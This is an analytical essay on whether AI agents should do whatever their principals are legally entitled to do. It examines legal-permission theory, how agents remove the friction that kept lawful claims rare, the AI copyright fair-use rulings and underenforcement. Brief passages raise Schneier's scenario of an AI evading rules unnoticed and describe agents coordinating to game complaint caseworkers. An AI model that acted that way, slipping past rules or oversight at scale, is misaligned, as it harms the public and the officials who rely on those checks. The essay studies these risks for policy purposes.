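# Legal permissions built around human limits and what happens when AI agents use them at scale

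## What a legal entitlement is and why it is proposed as the limit for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as filing, buying or negotiating, with little supervision. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Whoever builds or employs an agent has to decide what it should decline to do even when the principal asks. One answer, called the entitlement boundary in this report, is that the agent may do for its principal anything the principal is legally entitled to do, and nothing else.

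The rule is simple, but it relies on laws written with people in mind. Many laws permit an act on the unstated assumption that few will do it often, because it takes time, money, skill or nerve. AI agents remove much of that effort, and they also act in areas that no law yet addresses. Whether "the law allows it" is still a sufficient limit depends first on what it means for the law to allow something.

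### Two ways in which the law can allow something

A legal entitlement is something the law lets a person do, claim or demand, either by expressly granting it or by not forbidding it. The two can feel the same to the person who benefits. Someone in the European Union who buys a coat online may generally return it within fourteen days without giving a reason, because a directive expressly grants consumers that right. The same person may also ask the shop for a discount, not because a statute grants a right to ask, but because nothing forbids it.

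In a 1913 article, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld criticized lawyers for using the word "right" for several different relations, which he then distinguished. A person has a *claim* when someone else owes her a duty. For example, once she has withdrawn from the purchase of a coat, the shop must refund her. She has a *privilege* when she has no duty to refrain from doing something. She may ask for a discount, for instance, though the shop has no duty to grant it or even to reply. She has a *power* when she can change legal positions by her own act, as when she sends the notice of withdrawal that creates the shop's duty to refund. Much of what agents do for people is use privileges and powers, and using a power often creates work for someone else.

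The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act has *weak* permission when no norm forbids it, and *strong* permission when an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Hohfeld's privilege describes a legal relation between two people, however it arose, whereas von Wright's distinction depends on how the permission arose. An express grant like the fourteen-day rule is evidence that somebody considered the conduct. The absence of a prohibition is much poorer evidence of this, because legislators may have thought the conduct harmless or none of their business, or may never have thought of it.

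Even an express permission usually settles what kind of act is allowed but not how often or how much. The legislators who granted the fourteen-day right to return goods decided that a shopper may send back a coat. They probably did not decide whether a shopper may order every coat in the shop each week and return them all.

### Fidelity to law

The reasoning behind the entitlement boundary comes from the professional ethics of lawyers. Lawyers do things for clients that a decent person might hesitate to do for a friend, such as arguing that a client need not repay a genuine debt because the time limit for suing has passed. The usual defence is that a lawyer advances the client's interests within the law, does not judge the client's cause, and deserves no moral blame for the result. W. Bradley Wendel, in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010), keeps much of this defence, but on his view, known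 as fidelity to law, the lawyer protects the client's legal entitlements rather than every interest the client has.

Wendel defends this on political grounds. Citizens disagree about what justice requires, and further argument does not end the disagreement, but they need common rules to live together. Law comes from procedures that hear the competing positions, treat people roughly as equals, and settle the question for now. An adviser reopens a settled question for one client if she withholds something the law grants because she finds it distasteful, or if she helps the client evade a law she thinks foolish. Wendel's example is the 1998 American statute that lengthened copyright terms. He regards it as a favor to a few powerful companies, but holds that a lawyer may not treat it as void, though she may challenge it in court or lobby for its repeal.

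In the essay *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*, Wendel describes the lawyer's characteristic skill as applying legal norms, which may incorporate moral principles by reference but remain distinct from morality.

Wendel's account has two limits that the summary "if it's legal, do it" leaves out. First, an entitlement is a claim of right that a good-faith reading of the law supports, which excludes results obtained through loopholes, trickery, other people's mistakes or an institution's malfunction. Second, how far a lawyer may stretch the law depends on the setting. In court she may press a merely arguable claim because an opponent and a judge will test it, but she has less latitude when she gives advice in private, where nobody does. An AI agent that sends a demand to a small business with no lawyer looks more like the private adviser than the advocate, which would be a reason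 to read cautiously what the principal can claim.

William Simon, in the *Texas Law Review*, calls Wendel's account authoritarian. He writes that older writers on lawyers' ethics feared an oppressive state while Wendel fears anarchy, and that both resist the idea that lawyers should exercise complex judgment about the case in front of them. Wendel accepts that a lawyer can act rightly in her role and still have dirty hands, and he thinks a lawyer who feels this moral discomfort is more likely to ask whether good lawyering really requires the harmful step. His argument depends on tolerably fair lawmaking procedures and is weaker where they fall short. An AI agent built on his principles would have the same dependence, and it would question whether a harmful step was required only if its developer designed it to.

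### From lawyers to AI agents

The argument is almost the same when an agent takes the lawyer's place. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to start eviction proceedings against a tenant who is behind with the rent. Citizens disagree about when a landlord should be able to do this, and legislatures and courts have decided when he can. A developer who trains the agent to refuse lawful evictions replaces that public decision with the company's opinion for every landlord who uses the product. Letting the agent assist with unlawful evictions also overrides the decision, in the landlord's favour. On this argument, the agent should help the landlord do what the law allows but no more than that.

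The closest position to this one in the AI literature is in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Safety researchers call an agent *intent-aligned* if it reliably acts as its principal intended, and *value-aligned* if it also keeps to moral constraints that the principal cannot override. The proceedings present law as an alternative to value-alignment and a complement to intent-alignment. An agent works under the entitlement boundary if it does what its principal intends, refuses what the law forbids and has no further constraint.

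The proposal appeals largely because of where the rules come from. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of constraint than moral principles from outside the law, and that laws come from a small set of recognised texts, while morality has no equivalent set. Legal prohibitions also tend to be more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about their meaning. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, contrast this with current practice, in which companies write the documents that shape their models' behaviour, often opaquely and with little public input. Citizens can at least read a statute and press their representatives to amend it, and the amended text then becomes the agent's new standard. Legal limits also make agents more predictable. A tenant's adviser can look up what the landlord's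 agent may do next, which she couldn't do if it depended on a company's unpublished training choices.

Probably the best argument for this boundary, and one that any proposal for more restraint has to answer, is that agents that refuse lawful requests could become private censors. Stephen Pepper, another writer on lawyers' ethics, warned in the 1980s that lawyers who screened lawful requests by their own morals would be deciding who gets to use the law, which he called an "oligarchy of lawyers". A client whom one lawyer turns away can try another. That may be harder with agents, because many of them are likely to run on a handful of base models, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026). If a developer trained a refusal into one of those models, the principal would meet the same refusal in other products built on it.

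Most of these writers, however, claim less for the law than is needed to make legal entitlement the limit for AI agents. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, hold that a principal's authority never overrides the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want designers to build agents that obey human laws, rather than what an article in *Lawfare* calls "AI henchmen", which are loyal only to their principals. These positions concern what an agent must refuse to do. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient, and the workshop proceedings acknowledge that the law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour.

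Under the entitlement boundary, an agent must refuse unlawful acts but need not refuse anything the law allows. Arguments from legitimacy give good support to the first part of this rule. They support the second part only to the extent that lawmakers' failure to forbid an act reflects a decision about it, and with weak permissions it often does not.

The analogy with lawyers is also incomplete because a lawyer has limited hours and usually charges for them, and professional codes forbid her to bring frivolous or abusive claims. Clients therefore assert the entitlements that are worth the fee and let the rest go. The idea of fidelity to law developed when legal advisers were scarce, so its defenders had little reason to ask what would happen if every client asserted every entitlement.

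### The objection from scale

An invented example shows the difficulty. A public complaints service hears disputes between energy suppliers and one million households. Its founding statute lets any customer who is unhappy with a supplier's answer refer the complaint to the service for free, and requires the service to give a reasoned decision. In an ordinary year the average household has two lawful grounds for complaint, such as a missed appointment and an overestimated meter reading, which makes two million in total. Households refer 20,000 of these, or 1%, because each complaint takes about two hours of paperwork and typically brings in €30. The service has 40 caseworkers who each close 500 cases a year, which is just enough to keep up.

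Now some households hand the job to AI agents and tell them to claim everything they lawfully can. The agent reads each bill, compares it with the supplier's obligations, writes to the supplier and refers the complaint if the answer is unsatisfactory. No one lies or asks for money that is not due, and the rules expressly permit each referral. The entitlement boundary gives the agent no reason to hold back, and a household whose agent did so could fairly object that it had lost €30 because of someone else's scruples.

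One half of the scale objection is about this kind of case, in which agents use familiar permissions without tiring. The statute has not changed. What has gone is friction, the time, money, skill and trouble it takes to do something the law allows, which had kept 99 grounds in 100 out of the caseworkers' trays. (The legal scholar Harry Surden's term for a cost of this sort, where the state of technology sets it and it limits conduct much as a law would, is a latent structural constraint.)

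The other half is about conduct that no law addresses. Suppose that the agents of 50,000 households pool their results to learn which phrasings succeed with caseworkers, or time their referrals to arrive in the same week so that suppliers pay without checking. The drafters of the statute never pictured customers who could coordinate like this, and wrote nothing about it. The extra referrals at least rest on a text whose assumptions someone can examine, but the coordination may have only a weak permission, meaning that no law forbids it but nobody decided to allow it.

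Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, argues that existing laws were not designed for systems of superhuman speed, scale and ability, so agents that dutifully comply with them may still do social harm. He describes agents, potentially in the billions, making rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". He also expects agents to use the law as well as be subject to it, relying on contracts and courts for ordinary errands. In his example, an agent doing market research for a startup buys data under a contract and sues when the seller fails to deliver, although he notes that agents today have neither legal personhood nor standing to sue. He borrows a thought experiment from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system the world's financial information and all its laws and sets it the goal of "maximum profit legally".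 Schneier guesses that the system would find new ways around the rules, some of them beyond human comprehension, so that nobody would notice.

Kolt says only that this may happen, but the premises are fairly ordinary. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) lists abilities that agents might soon have, including copying themselves, delegating tasks to the copies and dealing with hundreds of people at once. Agents with much more limited abilities would still put the complaints service in difficulty.

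Kolt and colleagues suggest that existing rules written for humans could also limit the speed and scale at which AI systems operate, which would give people time to watch and intervene. That can work where a law requires a slow step, such as a waiting period or an appearance in person. The energy statute requires no such step, because its drafters had no need for one.

Kolt himself raises the main counterpoint, which is that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, whose capacities exceed a human's. A large company can operate around the clock, keep records indefinitely, and pursue a thousand lawsuits at once. Lawyers have long had to ask what care to expect of a "reasonable corporation" and whether a government can have a guilty mind. Kolt calls the law's record with them mixed.

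The comparison with corporations gives grounds for hope, but it is weaker support for the entitlement boundary than it first appears. Where the law has coped with corporations, it has often done so by changing what they may do, through competition statutes, compulsory audits and disclosure duties that private individuals do not bear. This suggests that legislatures can catch up with AI agents, but it leaves open whether existing permissions are an adequate limit until they do. Corporations have also acted mostly through employees, who must be paid for each hour of filing and who sometimes refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. Corporations are also comparatively few, so a regulator can contact each one. In the complaints case, a million households gain the capacity to file without limit, though no single household does anything unusual.

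## How to find the human limits a permission relies on

The energy statute gave people a free right to refer a complaint, but its text left out the two hours of paperwork that kept complaints rare. Someone who read only the text would have no reason to suspect that the service could handle just one in a hundred lawful complaints. To find such limits, a reader has to look at how people used a permission as well as at its wording.

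### Costs that do the work of a law

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) is the most useful guide to finding the human limits a permission relies on. It starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that four things restrain people: law, prices, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making conduct more burdensome. A landowner who wants to keep strangers out can rely on trespass law, build a fence, or do both.

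A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody put it there to keep people out. A latent structural constraint has a similar effect without anyone having intended it. One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Before courts put their records online, anyone could ask to see the file of a case, including any bank details or social security numbers in it. But that meant a trip to the records office, a request to a clerk and a search by hand through what might be thousands of pages. People did this for a case that mattered to them, and hardly anyone did it to strangers by the thousand. (Hartzog and Selinger (2015) use the word "obscurity" for protection that comes from the trouble of finding things out.)

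Surden then extends Hohfeld's idea of a claim. If the expense or effort of doing something to a person keeps others from doing it about as reliably as a duty would, she has something that works like a right, although no law contains it. Surden calls this a "constraint-right". The term mainly helps lawmakers notice such protections by prompting them to ask what statute the legislature would have needed without that expense or effort.

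Lawmakers tend to miss these practical limits for two reasons. Nobody set the limits, so there is no text to look up, as there is with a statute. Also, while a limit keeps some conduct rare, few people complain about the conduct, so legislators have no occasion to ask what is preventing it. Surden concludes that the lack of a legal protection is poor evidence that society decided to do without one. With weak permissions, then, the law may also be silent because friction was already keeping the conduct within bounds.

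Latent constraints also fail differently from laws. A speed limit deters drivers with the threat of a fine, and some speed anyway, whereas a car whose software caps it at 100 miles an hour can't go faster. Surden says that structural constraints mostly work like the software cap. They make conduct nearly impossible while they last, and nothing hinders it once they are gone. New technology tends to remove these constraints by reducing the effort and expense that held the conduct back. He compares the effect to repealing a law, except that nobody votes on it. Without a vote, lawmakers may not notice the change.

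He proposes that lawmakers identify the friction that a new technology reduces, work out which unwanted conduct that friction had held back, and then look for another constraint that stops this conduct without restricting other conduct. He doesn't recommend restoring the old friction in full, because friction blocks harmless and useful acts along with bad ones.

Surden treats whether an intrusion is "unwanted" as a question of public policy, and he mostly assumes that the intrusions in his privacy examples are. That assumption is harder to make about complaints, returns or objections, where the legislature has expressly invited people to make them.

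### What using a permission used to cost

Surden discusses cost in general terms. For AI agents, it helps to break this down into six limits (money, time, skill, attention, exposure and fatigue) and ask whether an agent removes each one. Exposure means having to put one's name to something and face the reaction. For example, anyone in England may object to a building project by commenting on its planning application, and the council must take relevant comments into account.

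| Cost | For a person objecting alone | With an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Nothing to file, though some people pay a planning consultant | Cheap advice replaces the consultant |
| Time | An evening with the drawings | A few minutes |
| Skill | Knowing that loss of light counts and loss of property value generally does not | The agent supplies it |
| Attention | Noticing the application before the deadline | The agent can watch every application in the district |
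| Exposure | The neighbour can usually read the objection and see who sent it | Mostly remains, because the principal's name is still on it |
| Fatigue | Most people give up after one or two | Gone |

Attention and fatigue limit how often people use a permission, but they are easy to overlook. They probably explain better than money does why a resident objects to the extension next door but not to the other four hundred planning applications in the district that year. An agent removes both limits almost completely. Exposure is the limit most likely to remain, so it is worth checking whether a permission requires a name. Where the law accepts anonymous requests, an agent's principal may face no practical limit at all.

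Such a list explains why an act was rare, but not whether its rarity was good, which depends on who didn't do it.

### Screening

Screening occurs when the burden of making a claim keeps some claims out, both weak and strong. Economists have studied its deliberate use. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, considered how a government can direct a benefit to the people who need it most when it can't observe need directly. One of their answers is to impose an "ordeal", a burden on applicants that benefits nobody. Eyal and Herlitz, introducing a symposium on the ethics of ordeals, give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples.

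An ordeal works because people apply only if they expect to gain more from the benefit than they lose by applying. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit, another would gain 10, and applying would reduce either person's wellbeing by 11. The first applies and ends up 89 units better off, while the second doesn't apply because doing so would leave them 1 unit worse off. The government has then identified the person in greater need without examining anyone.

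Nichols and Zeckhauser add that an ordeal sorts better when it burdens those who need the benefit most the least. Their example is Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, which at the time would pay for some patients' treatment only if they stayed in hospital. Very ill people usually want to be in hospital anyway, so the condition burdens them little, but it discourages people with milder complaints. The condition can still fail individual patients badly, as it did a little girl with viral encephalitis who was well enough to live at home but would have lost her cover by leaving hospital. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not object to the exception, but thought the rule might still be efficient on average.

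Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues ran a field experiment in Indonesia in which some areas required people to apply for aid. According to a reader's comment on Roving Bandit's *A simple way to improve targeting* (2012), a blog post about the experiment, the requirement improved targeting, but moving the test centre further away only reduced the number of applications. If that is right, a small obstacle can do most of the useful sorting, and a larger one mainly deters people from applying.

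An agent that handles the application makes an ordeal ineffective by reducing the burden for everybody at once. In the example above, the person who stood to gain 10 now applies too.

### A complaints scheme in numbers

Friction that nobody designed also screens claims, but less selectively. Suppose 100,000 people each have a possible complaint against a company, and a public scheme awards £200 for each successful complaint. Ten thousand have a strong complaint, with a 60% chance of success, and the other 90,000 have a weak one, with a 5% chance. A strong complaint is then worth £120 on average to the person who files it (0.6 × £200), and a weak one £10 (0.05 × £200).

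Filing is free but takes effort. Most people would value that effort at £60. For four in ten, whether their complaint is strong or weak, it comes to £150, perhaps because they work shifts, struggle with official English or have to pay for childcare. If people file only when a complaint is worth more than the effort, nobody with a weak complaint files. Of those with a strong complaint, 6,000 file. The other 4,000 do not, because the complaint is worth £120 and the effort comes to £150.

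Now an agent offers to do the whole job for £1. Every complaint is worth more than that, so all 100,000 people file.

| | By hand (£60 or £150) | Through an agent (£1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong complaints filed | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Weak complaints filed | 0 | 90,000 |
| Complaints that succeed | 3,600 | 10,500 |
| Success rate | 60% | 10.5% |
| Total awards | £720,000 | £2,100,000 |
| Complainants' total cost | £360,000 | £100,000 |

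These figures depend on the scheme deciding 100,000 cases as carefully as it decided 6,000, which would be hard. They also depend on people knowing how strong their complaints are. Some people underrate a good case and give up, so the difficulty of complaining deters people who lack confidence as well as people with weak cases.

Friction kept out every weak complaint, as a well-designed ordeal would. It also kept out 4,000 people whose complaints were as good as those of the 6,000 who filed, because the cost of filing depended on their circumstances, not on the merits. Any uniform cost between £10 and £120 would have admitted all 10,000 strong complaints and none of the weak ones, which is why lawmakers who want to replace lost friction often think of deposits and fees.

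The example also shows why Surden expects latent constraints to fail suddenly. If better software gradually cut the effort for everyone from £60 to £11, no weak complaints would arrive, but a further cut to £9 would bring all 90,000. An official who watched the number of complaints as the effort fell would have little warning.

The weak complaints include 4,500 that would succeed, more than the 3,600 that succeeded under the old system. If the 5% success rate reflects seemingly weak complaints that turn out on investigation to be justified, friction was denying 4,500 people money they were owed. If it reflects mistakes by tired caseworkers, the agent has brought about 4,500 wrong awards. Anyone judging a real scheme would need to know which explanation is right, and they couldn't tell from the success rate alone.

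### Part of the bargain, or an injustice

People who agree on all of these numbers can still disagree about whether the old limit deserved to survive.

On one view, the legislature could afford generous terms because the effort of complaining limited how many people would do it. A legislature that offers free filing, a reasoned decision and £200 has some idea of what that will cost. Had it expected 100,000 complaints, it might have charged for them or set the award at £50. A small model by Nichols and Zeckhauser shows how a restriction can benefit the person restricted. Two people differ in what they can earn, and the government wants to transfer money to the lower earner without tempting the higher earner to work less and pose as poor. With no cap on the recipient's earnings, the largest transfer that avoids this is 1.25 units. If the government caps her earnings below what she would choose,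 posing as poor becomes less attractive, and the transfer can rise to 1.575. The restriction raises her utility from 3.454 to 3.500. Similarly, a complainant could be better off with a tiresome scheme that pays £200 than with an effortless one that pays £50.

On this view, a person whose agent files everything takes advantage of wording that lawmakers would have written differently, and harms people who relied on the old volume of filings, such as the taxpayers who fund the scheme and the complainants waiting in the queue.

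On the other view, the limit was an injustice that persisted because it was hard to see. The statute gave the right to everyone, but four thousand people with good complaints went without compensation for reasons such as lack of time, which no legislature would openly write into the law. Lawyers who campaign for access to justice have long made the same criticism of courts, where many people can't afford to enforce their undisputed rights.

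Friction also didn't restrain everyone equally. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in a 1974 article that "repeat players", such as insurers and finance companies, do better in litigation than people who go to court once in their lives, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and expertise over many cases and can accept losing one to win a useful precedent. An agent that charges a tenant £1 to file her claim gives her some of the advantages her landlord's insurer already had.

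Solove's *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* describes the same problem in data protection. Laws give people rights over their personal data, but individuals can't exercise them systematically enough to make much difference. An agent that wrote to every company holding its principal's data would make these rights considerably more effective, but it would solve only part of the problem. Solove also doubts that people have the expertise to make meaningful choices about their data, and he favours controlling what companies do over relying on individuals.

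Another objection, based on dignity, is that making people do pointless work for benefits they are already entitled to can humiliate them. Eyal and Herlitz trace this objection to the philosopher Avishai Margalit. It would hold even if the ordeal sorted applicants perfectly.

The access argument is strong for the 4,000 people with good complaints. It shows that a developer who made agents hold back merely to keep the number of complaints at its old level would be enforcing a rule that no legislature passed. The argument is much weaker for the 90,000 people with weak complaints, unless their occasional successes are genuine. The bargain argument gives a good reason to worry about those 90,000 complaints but almost no reason to keep out a strong one. Much of the disagreement comes from each side thinking about a different group.

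### A test for the old limit

Three questions help separate the part of an old limit that deserves a replacement from the part that doesn't. Did lawmakers or courts rely on the limit? Whom did it exclude? What did it protect?

Every permission took some time, effort or money to use, so we need evidence that anyone was counting on this to limit its use. A budget that funded caseworkers for 6,000 complaints would be good evidence. So would a judgment that allowed some broad freedom because abusing it would be too laborious to matter. Low use alone shows very little. Surden says it is often unclear whether policymakers chose to leave something to a latent constraint or whether the constraint just happened to exist.

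Finding out whom the limit excluded requires comparing the people who used the permission with those who could have but didn't. If the two groups differed mainly in the strength of their claims, the limit filtered claims by merit. If they differed mainly in income, language or health, it filtered people by their circumstances, and its disappearance is mostly beneficial.

The last question is whether the friction protected something anyone was entitled to keep. In the complaints scheme, it left caseworkers time to give strong complaints proper attention, which other complainants have a fair interest in. It also saved the company from paying £200 to each person who had a good case but did not complain. The company had no right to that saving, because it owed the money whether or not anyone asked for it.

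If the scheme's budget did assume about 6,000 complaints, then under this test some limit on weak complaints is worth keeping in another form, but the extra burden on four people in ten is not. Surden's advice to constrain only the unwanted conduct leads to the same conclusion.

The test is less decisive when a limit protected something valuable that nobody had promised to protect, as in a current dispute in copyright law.

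### Learning from books, at human and machine scale

Anyone may read a novel, learn from how its author writes and produce a competing novel, because copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas. Human limits have always restricted how much a person can use this permission. Learning to write takes years, and even a quick writer finishes only a few books a year.

Copyright has lost latent constraints before. Surden describes how copying a text was slow and expensive until photocopiers, personal computers and the internet made it easy, and how restrictions were built into the technology partly to make copying hard again. Copying without permission was often already unlawful, so a prohibition remained after copying became easy. Learning is different because no law ever restricted how much one reader could learn.

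AI companies train language models on copies of books. In the United States, making such copies without permission infringes copyright unless a defence such as fair use applies. A court deciding on fair use weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. It is more likely to find a use fair if the use is "transformative", meaning it makes something new with a different purpose.

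In June 2025 two judges of the federal court for Northern California ruled on this within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. They argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to train a person to read and write, and that they should be able to prevent it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison and used it to reject their argument. He held that authors cannot exclude anyone from using their works for learning as such, in a reply quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). He compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", in a passage reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic won a fair use hearing*. The authors also feared a flood of competing books, but he declined to count this as a harm to their market, according to the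 US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered the same comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. His *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes Alsup's remark that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also produce an explosion of competing works, and calls the analogy "inapt". He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren is nothing like creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. In his example, readers would still buy Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but a model that can generate endless biographies of Lyndon Johnson would reduce sales of the lesser-known ones and weaken the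 incentive to write more.

*Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) notes that both judges found the training highly transformative. They disagreed about whether quantity matters. Alsup asked what kind of act training is, found that it resembles learning, and extended the permission for learning to cover it. Chhabria thought the permission had been harmless partly because humans are slow. His order doesn't use Surden's vocabulary, but it is a clear judicial statement that removing friction can change what a permission ought to cover.

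The test from the previous section partly supports each judge. The drafters of American copyright law never had to decide whether learning should stay free if a single reader could produce a thousand books, which weakens any claim that they approved of it. Judges can consider this change under fair use because the Supreme Court has told them to consider significant changes in technology. Few other permissions come with such an instruction. The old limit kept out people who had a story to tell but lacked the time or skill to write it. It also protected writers' income and, through that, the supply of new books.

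Commentators dispute how far that income is at risk. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders and so has an interest in the outcome, argues in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that the speed and scale of AI make the comparison with schoolchildren absurd. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) takes the opposite side and criticises Chhabria. It argues that the evidence so far suggests AI tends to support human research and creation more than it replaces them, although some fields may suffer.

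Chhabria's reasoning about dilution also carries less legal weight than its confident tone suggests. Meta won because the authors presented no evidence that Llama's output would dilute the market for their books. His remarks about dilution therefore did not decide the case, and no other judge has to follow them.

An appeal in either case looks unlikely to resolve the matter soon. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, and National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and dismissed the case. The settlement covers books that the company downloaded from pirate libraries, for which Alsup had rejected the fair use defence. *Kadrey* continues, but over the claim that Meta uploaded copyrighted works while using the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

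The first federal appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on memos made from 25,000 headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. The Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court said that ROSS could have used the freely available judgments but chose the headnotes because they were easier, and that "ease is not a justification for copying". The court expressly distinguished ROSS's tool, which only retrieved existing passages, from models that generate new text. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) therefore describes the law on generative AI as still up to the trial courts.

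One of those courts now has some evidence about scale. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and at a hearing on 21 October 2026 their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Anthropic's lawyer answered that demand for the publishers' lyrics had not fallen and that the publishers could point to no specific harm. Judge Eumi Lee did not rule that day. The publishers' figure leaves her with a difficulty that also arises in the complaints scheme, because it measures how often people asked Claude for lyrics but not how many of them would otherwise have paid a songwriter and how many would have gone without.

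## How to judge laws written to be enforced only sometimes

Enforcing a prohibition takes effort, just as using a permission does. Suppose a town council lets cafés keep tables on the pavement until nine in the evening and sets a £500 fine for leaving them out later. Most owners bring their tables in at about ten, but few are fined, because the council's two inspectors have other work and neighbours who notice rarely bother to complain. Lawyers call it underenforcement when authorities regularly pursue only a fraction of the breaches a law covers. Legislators usually know this will happen, and they would probably have written many prohibitions differently if they had expected every breach to be penalised.

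### Why legislators forbid more than they mean to punish

This is partly because broad rules are easier to write and violations of them are easier to prove. The council could have tried to describe the evenings when late tables disturb nobody, based on the weather, the width of the pavement and the age of the people upstairs. A nine o'clock limit is simpler, and an inspector can overlook the harmless cases. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, write that legislators implicitly assumed leniency and discretion when they created such laws.

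Politics also helps explain why some strict laws are rarely enforced. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren suggests calling such laws "optimal hypocrisy", because the strict text satisfies the activists who demanded it. Light enforcement presumably keeps everyone else from objecting. His favourite example is the motorway near his home in Maryland, where the posted limit is 55 miles per hour and anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind.

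Some laws let private parties choose whether to enforce them. The legal scholar Tim Wu calls infringements that a copyright holder could stop but so far has not "tolerated uses." *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) explains why a company might tolerate them. A film studio may not have decided whether clips that fans post online are theft or free advertising. It says nothing while it waits, because announcing its approval would make the copying lawful.

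Zittrain takes another, subtler reason from the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen. Law contains rules for how the public should behave and rules for how judges should treat people who misbehave, and the two need not match. A statute can set a heavy penalty for an offense while judges quietly spare a defendant who acted under duress. This works only as long as people don't count on leniency in advance.

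### What a fine means when few people pay it

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. A person deciding whether to break a rule faces an expected penalty equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If inspectors catch 2% of late tables, the £500 fine costs a café owner £10 per breach on average (0.02 × £500).

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty if the fine stays at £500 | Fine that keeps the expected penalty at £10 |
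| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | £10 | £500 |
| 20% | £100 | £50 |
| 100% | £500 | £10 |

Detecting breaches costs the council money, while raising the fine costs it almost nothing, so a high fine that few people pay is a cheap way to deter breaches. The size of a fine therefore often reflects how rarely lawmakers expected officials to impose it. If detection rises from 2% to 100% and the fine stays the same, the average penalty per breach becomes fifty times larger, even though lawmakers never voted for the increase.

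Suppose leaving her tables out for an extra hour earns a café owner £40 and annoys her neighbours to an extent they would value at £5. If the expected penalty is £10, she leaves the tables out, and the town is £35 better off overall. If full enforcement at the old fine raises the expected penalty to £500, she brings them in. Full enforcement at that fine therefore stops breaches that do more good than harm, along with the ones the council cared about. With full detection and a £10 fine, she would leave the tables out and pay each time.

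The formula assumes that people know the odds of being caught and treat a small chance of a large loss like a certain small loss, and many don't. People may also start to see a £10 fine every evening as rent for the pavement, which would be a poor result if the council wanted the tables gone. But the arithmetic shows that nobody can judge a fine without knowing the detection rate it was meant for.

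### An agent that is too strict with everyone

Underenforcement distorts in two ways the limits of what an agent is entitled to do. The first concerns its actions towards other people. Anyone may tell the council about a café table left out late, so an agent may report every such table in town, every evening, if its principal asks. The effort of complaining used to screen out reports from people who weren't much bothered. With an agent, a rival owner or a neighbour with a grudge can truthfully report every violation without effort.

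Tolerance of this kind lasts only if everyone who could complain holds back, so it can end even when nearly all of them prefer it. Suppose the street has 40 cafés, and each of the other 39 owners has a 5% chance of using an agent that reports every breach. The chance that at least one of them does is 86% (1 − 0.95³⁹). If each owner's chance is only 1%, it is still 32%.

The other distortion affects the principal. An owner whose late tables the council ignores still has a duty to bring them in at nine, so in Hohfeld's terms she has no privilege to leave them out. She is just unlikely to be penalised. Courts rarely treat a statute as repealed because it has long gone unenforced, though the doctrine that allows this, called desuetude, survives in a few places, such as West Virginia and, for some very old Acts, Scotland. So an agent that does only what its principal is legally entitled to do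 must refuse to schedule her staff to clear the tables at ten. She then loses an hour's trade that her competitors keep, which gives her a reason to look for a less scrupulous agent.

Cars raise the same problem with higher stakes. Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* describes hypothetical roads where every vehicle is fully automated and has software that prevents it from speeding. That might work well if all the cars changed together, but a single car that obeyed the speed limit on Van Doren's motorway would be a hazard.

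An agent that only gives advice can avoid some of this by telling the owner what her permit says and leaving the decision to her. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) describes a similar choice for drivers entering a tunnel with section speed control. They can still speed, but the system reads number plates and enforces the limit against everyone who does. An agent that drives the car or writes the staff rota can't leave the decision to its principal so easily, because it would commit or arrange the breach itself.

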